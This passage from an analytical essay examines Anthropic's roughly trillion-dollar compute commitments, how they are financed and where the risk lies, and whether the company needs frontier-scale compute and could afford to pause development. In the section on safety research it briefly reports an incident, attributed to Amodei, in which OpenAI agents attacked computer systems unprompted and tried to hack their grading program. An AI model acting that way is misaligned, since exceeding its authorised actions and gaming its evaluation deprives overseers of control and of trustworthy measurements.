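The last figure is the one to use. It already includes the SpaceX contracts and the leases, so adding them would count them twice. It's less clear whether it includes the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. If it doesn't, the full amount is more than $1 trillion.

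About half of the total, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found that $213.8 billion of the 2 November total depends on conditions, such as a supplier securing financing or premises, or covers contracts that someone has a right to end.

The SpaceX figure is also a maximum. Spending under the two contracts should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, but either side could leave both by the end of May 2027. From October to May, spending would total at most about $25 billion.

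The firmest part is the minimum spending with the three big cloud providers, which Anthropic owes regardless of use, although it can cancel any part that Microsoft fails to deliver. Sean gives the amended minimums as $121.3 billion for Google, through July 2033, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, through June 2033. Together they make up 31% of the 2 November total.

The Google minimum is well below the $200 billion over five years reported in Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026). Both figures could be right if the larger one included spending above the minimum or some of the later TPU capacity.

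Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint*, puts Anthropic's power capacity at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025 and 5 for 2026, and expects it to reach 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 by 2028, growing about 2.2 times a year. Its computing power could triple annually if new chips also did about 36% more work per watt each year. That would match the threefold growth Brown described, but his figure was for spending across the whole industry, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

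### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is the company's plan to lease chips itself and house them in data centres that partners run for it. The first site opened in 2026. Anthropic doesn't intend to own most of the sites. It spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its leases that had not yet started had reached $321.4 billion. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them* that the investors Macquarie and GIC will pay for the buildings at one group of new American sites, and Anthropic will rent them.

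The plan is to secure buildings and power early and choose most of the chips later. A company that can use several kinds of chip can then wait to see which offers the best value. The plan also delays the larger expense. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion for a little over a gigawatt of TPU systems and $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. The chips therefore needed around three times as much debt per gigawatt as the buildings.

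Anthropic leases its Broadcom equipment for five years, but some of its power and building contracts last 20 years. Some of those contracts also pass on the cost of natural gas without a limit. If Anthropic needs less compute in the 2030s, it could stop replacing the chips but might still be paying for the power.

The five-year term also suggests that Forlini's $125.2 billion of "data centre" leases is mostly for chips. It may be the same obligation as the $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases that Rijo reports, without the interest.

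### Who takes the risk

Epoch AI, a research group, studied nearly $50 billion of this debt to find out whether a lack of finance would slow the growth of AI compute. For the TPUs, a company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years, using the rent to repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and it covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

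Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest portion, $24 billion, which had Broadcom's support. They wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without it. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points would be $660 million a year, but some of that difference is because the lenders of the supported portion also get repaid first.

The arrangement for the buildings is similar. A company called Fluidstack rents five sites for Anthropic's use, and Google would cover part of the lenders' loss if Fluidstack stopped paying.

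Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth, and there is good evidence for this in deals of this size. Lenders committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. But Broadcom supported about 87% of the TPU debt, so the deals mainly show that lenders will lend to Anthropic when a richer company shares the risk. The debt Epoch AI studied is also less than 6% of Anthropic's commitments. Google and Broadcom would have to take on far more risk to support the rest in the same way.

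Whether they have to pay will depend on Anthropic's sales. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or $2.07 of revenue for each dollar of compute. In the third quarter, that figure fell to $1.72.

Anthropic blamed the fall on $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity it orders years ahead. If short-term compute cost about 50% more, price alone would explain the whole fall. In that case Anthropic Direct should help, because the company plans to replace short-term capacity as its own sites open. However, the ratio leaves out salaries and other costs, and is a poor guide to capacity that hasn't arrived.

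Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. That rule is sensible if the forecasts are good, but so far Anthropic has repeatedly underestimated demand.

### Whether several suppliers bring independence

Anthropic's suppliers Amazon and Google have less formal control than their investments might suggest, because they hold mainly non-voting shares. Each would also lose money if Anthropic failed. Google's 13.7% stake was worth about $150 billion at the price of the share sale.

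Amazon, Google and Microsoft have practical power over Anthropic because they supply its compute. Anthropic warned investors that the three companies could put their own needs first in a shortage, and could learn about its business from the capacity it orders. All three also sell Claude to their customers. A supplier could hurt Anthropic by delivering late, even unintentionally.

Using several kinds of chip gives Anthropic a better position in negotiations. It can credibly threaten to place its next order elsewhere because its engineers have already adapted Claude to other suppliers' chips. It can't easily replace an existing supplier, though, since nobody keeps gigawatts of spare accelerators and Anthropic's minimum payments to that supplier would continue for years.

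Google's share of the risk also extends beyond its cloud contract. The Broadcom leases and Google's minimum total $282.5 billion, or about 31% of all commitments, excluding the extra TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Google also supports the rent on some of the buildings that Anthropic Direct needs, so the plan to depend less on the big cloud providers still relies partly on Google.

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's main AI GPUs as well as TPUs and Trainium, so a long interruption there would cut off new supplies of all three. Brown's strategy protects Anthropic well against a bad chip or a single late data centre, but much less against a general shortage, when Google and Amazon would need the same chips themselves.

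## Does a safety-focused company need frontier-scale compute?

Anthropic's case for buying compute on this scale is that a company worried about AI does more good by building the most capable models than by abstaining. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out much of this argument. The company thought AI's effects might rival those of the industrial revolution and could begin within a decade, and it wasn't confident they would be good. It argued that some dangers appear only in large models, so safety researchers need to work with those models. It also admitted that this work could speed up dangerous technology.

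Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, restated the argument in November and put more weight on influencing other companies. Taken together, the two texts give an argument with five premises:

1. Other companies will build powerful AI whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Some safety research requires frontier models.
3. A leading company can change what its rivals do and what governments require.
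4. Leading requires compute on the scale of its rivals'.
5. The good this does outweighs any harm from speeding up the race.

Brown has said less about this question than his colleagues have. In an August 2025 interview with Y Combinator, he said the founders took scaling laws seriously and expected that people would eventually hand over control to AI. He also said he was unsure at the time whether leaving OpenAI was right for the world. The argument about influencing rivals comes from Amodei, and it depends on the compute that Brown is responsible for supplying.

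### Whether others would build it anyway

Karpf (2026) replied to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable to build. That is a good argument for regulation, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have stopped other companies by staying out. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the others would soon have reached Claude's level without Anthropic.

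The premise is weaker when applied to China. Amodei rejects a halt partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models and algorithms to steal and weaker model outputs to train their own models on (distillation). So Anthropic's progress may speed up some of the competition that the company gives as a reason for building.

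### What safety research needs

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) makes the best case for studying frontier models. Amodei says a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

By 2026 researchers had much more to study. Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program grading them. Researchers could hardly have seen this behavior in a weak model.

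This shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not that they need to work for a company that trains them. Amodei's own plan would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the same kind of access as employees. Outsiders can't decide how a company trains its next model, though, and they need its permission for access. Anthropic volunteered for the arrangement, so having a willing company at the frontier did help.

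Amodei now calls current models an almost endless gold mine for alignment research, and thinks an extra year or two to study them would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, safety research is a weaker reason to build the next Claude than it was to build today's.

### Influence on rivals

Amodei calls his mechanism a "race to the top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He thinks the approach works best for the leading company, but still works to some extent for the others.

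In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 statement, Matuschak objected that the company hadn't explained why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety work. He also objected that it hadn't dealt with the incentives its founders, funders and employees would have to go faster. Amodei's recruiting story partly answers the first objection, but it is his own account, and it covers only practices that job candidates know and care about.

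The events of 2026 offer some support. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, and Amodei says a White House accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed. But rivals can praise an essay without acting on it. Anthropic also wasn't the only source of pressure. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace AI development.

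OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures its models' prediction error before any later training. He suggested that companies set limits based partly on loss, and not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and wrote the scaling-laws paper with Brown and others.

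Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's reasoning allows a company to race to the top from second place. Anthropic's influence probably depends on having a product and employees that its rivals envy, but it's much less clear that it depends on having the best model.

### How much compute that takes

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was about $8.9 billion, and serving customers probably made up less than a third of it. Herrera and Kahn put the cost of serving at $2.4 billion, which would be 27% of the bill. Their figure for research computing, $9.7 billion, is more than the whole bill, so it probably includes salaries and other research costs. That would leave about $6.5 billion of compute for developing models.

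Training any one model requires very little of Anthropic's compute. Kaplan says Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Project Rainier could perform that many operations in about four and a half days at 40% of its peak speed.

Kaplan also says that better algorithms have contributed more than extra compute to recent gains in capability. OpenAI's data support this. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. If extra compute alone explained both rates, and OpenAI's compute had tripled every year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 2,000-fold a year, which is impossible. The data come from OpenAI's own code, so the acceleration may be different for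 other kinds of text.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two claims are compatible because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. A company that wants to keep up therefore needs a lot of compute even if its final training runs are modest.

Staying a few months behind the leader wouldn't save a company much compute. If the leader's compute triples every year, a company four months behind needs about 69% as much, and one six months behind needs 58%. A follower could save more by copying ideas that the leader has already tested.

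Anthropic needs compute on roughly its rivals' scale to compete with them in developing more capable models, but most safety experiments on an existing model need far less. The share of the $6.5 billion that went to safety research isn't public, so the total is weak evidence of how much safety work the compute makes possible.

### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

Some critics say Anthropic's leaders led people to expect that the company wouldn't push the frontier. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about that model, reports that Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post adds that this was never a hard public commitment.

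*What could be more topical on the EAF*, another forum post, makes the broader accusation that leaders repeatedly told investors and staff, or let them believe, that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models. The company later released Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier and, according to the post, never clearly acknowledged a change of policy.

A private impression isn't a promise, and plans made before ChatGPT could reasonably change after it. But the frontier argument requires outsiders to trust Anthropic's judgement about when to hold back. If the company did change its mind about something this important, it should have said so.

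The best defence is that Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, and OpenAI started the commercial race anyway with ChatGPT. Amodei says the company has since given up revenue or much of its lead many times for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says at other times it doesn't, or has no choice.

That defence has weakened as Anthropic has gained ground, because a company that trails the leaders adds little to the pressure on them. By September 2026 Karpf was describing Anthropic as winning the race, and Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals towards better safety but also pushes them to race towards superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's safety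 standards badly inadequate.

Nobody has measured either effect, so the last premise is a matter of judgement. It is easier to accept if the company stays close to the leaders and uses its influence to promote rules for everyone than if it tries to stay ahead.

### Large contracts and calls to slow down

Before Anthropic signed its largest contracts, Amodei was worried about overspending on compute. At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said some companies in the industry were taking reckless risks. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, he explained that a company has to order data centres a year or two before it knows what it will earn. If it buys enough compute for revenue of $1 trillion a year but earns $800 billion, he said, nothing can save it from bankruptcy.

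Two months later Anthropic signed its $100 billion agreement with Amazon, and by November its total commitments had reached about $900 billion. These commitments don't simply reverse Amodei's warning against buying for an optimistic forecast, because sales had since grown several times over and many of the payments are conditional or years away. But Anthropic told investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet them, which is the kind of dependence on growth he had warned about.

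Meanwhile, Amodei had come to support pacing the frontier, which means controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. In September he gave two reasons: the attacks by OpenAI's agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI increasingly does the work of building better AI. He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Anthropic committed to this alone.
- **Limits on the rate of progress.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on these, with government support where the law requires it.
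- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Mowshowitz likewise took the October prospectus to mean that, apart from the evaluators, Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. By his reading, Anthropic also made recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warned that it would otherwise lose to its rivals. This plan is harder to reconcile with Amodei's essay than the spending is, because the company was asking investors to fund the process its chief executive most wanted to slow down.

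Anthropic then did more on its own than the prospectus had suggested. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November until at least January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its parameters from theft, and that no particular incident caused the delay. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security.

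According to Parekh, Anthropic also won't use a new frontier model for research into more capable ones until 14 days after training ends, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Amodei calls all these steps experiments, and the 14-day wait is well short of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing, "A six-week delay is very substantial." When companies are only a few months apart, it could use up much of a lead. Investors didn't seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the shares rose on the news. Investors may have cared more about Amodei's other announcements, or doubted that the delay would do much harm.

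### Whether the contracts prevent a pause

A longer pause would test Anthropic's finances, because its payments are much less flexible than its income. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many customers can leave with little or no notice. According to Herrera and Kahn, customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future purchases as of June 2026. Anthropic owes suppliers more than six times that, $69.8 billion, in the year after September. The company now offers discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments.

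So far customers have mostly bought more. Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026) gives the company's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning existing customers spent roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. That is remarkable, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if a rival had a clearly better model.

Anthropic's $131 billion in cash could cover losses during a pause for a time. If revenue held at the third quarter's pace of $68 billion a year and costs other than compute stayed at about $31 billion, the shortfall in the first year would be about $33 billion. Payments to suppliers would then rise to an average of about $117 billion a year through 2030, and the cash would run out around the end of 2028. If revenue halved immediately, the cash would last about a year and a half.

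This estimate is cautious because it leaves out money from the share sale and includes the SpaceX payments, which Anthropic could end early. Anthropic could clearly afford to pause for several months, but not to stop growing for many years.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies slow down by moving compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work, which would keep the chips in use. In its illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 19%, raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%, and raises the share for other research, including safety, from 4% to 11%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, by a year. Anthropic had to ration Claude in early 2026, so it could probably sell much of the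 extra capacity, though perhaps at lower prices.

The greater threat to Anthropic's income is falling behind rivals. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, found that more than 80% of its revenue came from models no more than six months old. Most of that revenue would survive a pause if nothing better were available, because customers who move to each new Claude would keep using the old one, but a rival might offer a better model.

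The third quarter of 2026 is a mild example. Mowshowitz says Claude compared poorly with its rivals' models for a while, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. Customers didn't leave in large numbers, and the season or other factors may have contributed to the slowdown.

Shareholders would also find it hard to prevent a pause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can choose most of the board. Brown and the other founders hold a majority of the votes on most other matters.

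The contracts therefore make a long pause by Anthropic alone expensive, but they don't rule out a short one. They also give the company a financial reason to want rules that bind everyone. If its rivals had to slow down too, customers would have less reason to leave, and Anthropic could keep paying for its compute with revenue from its existing models.
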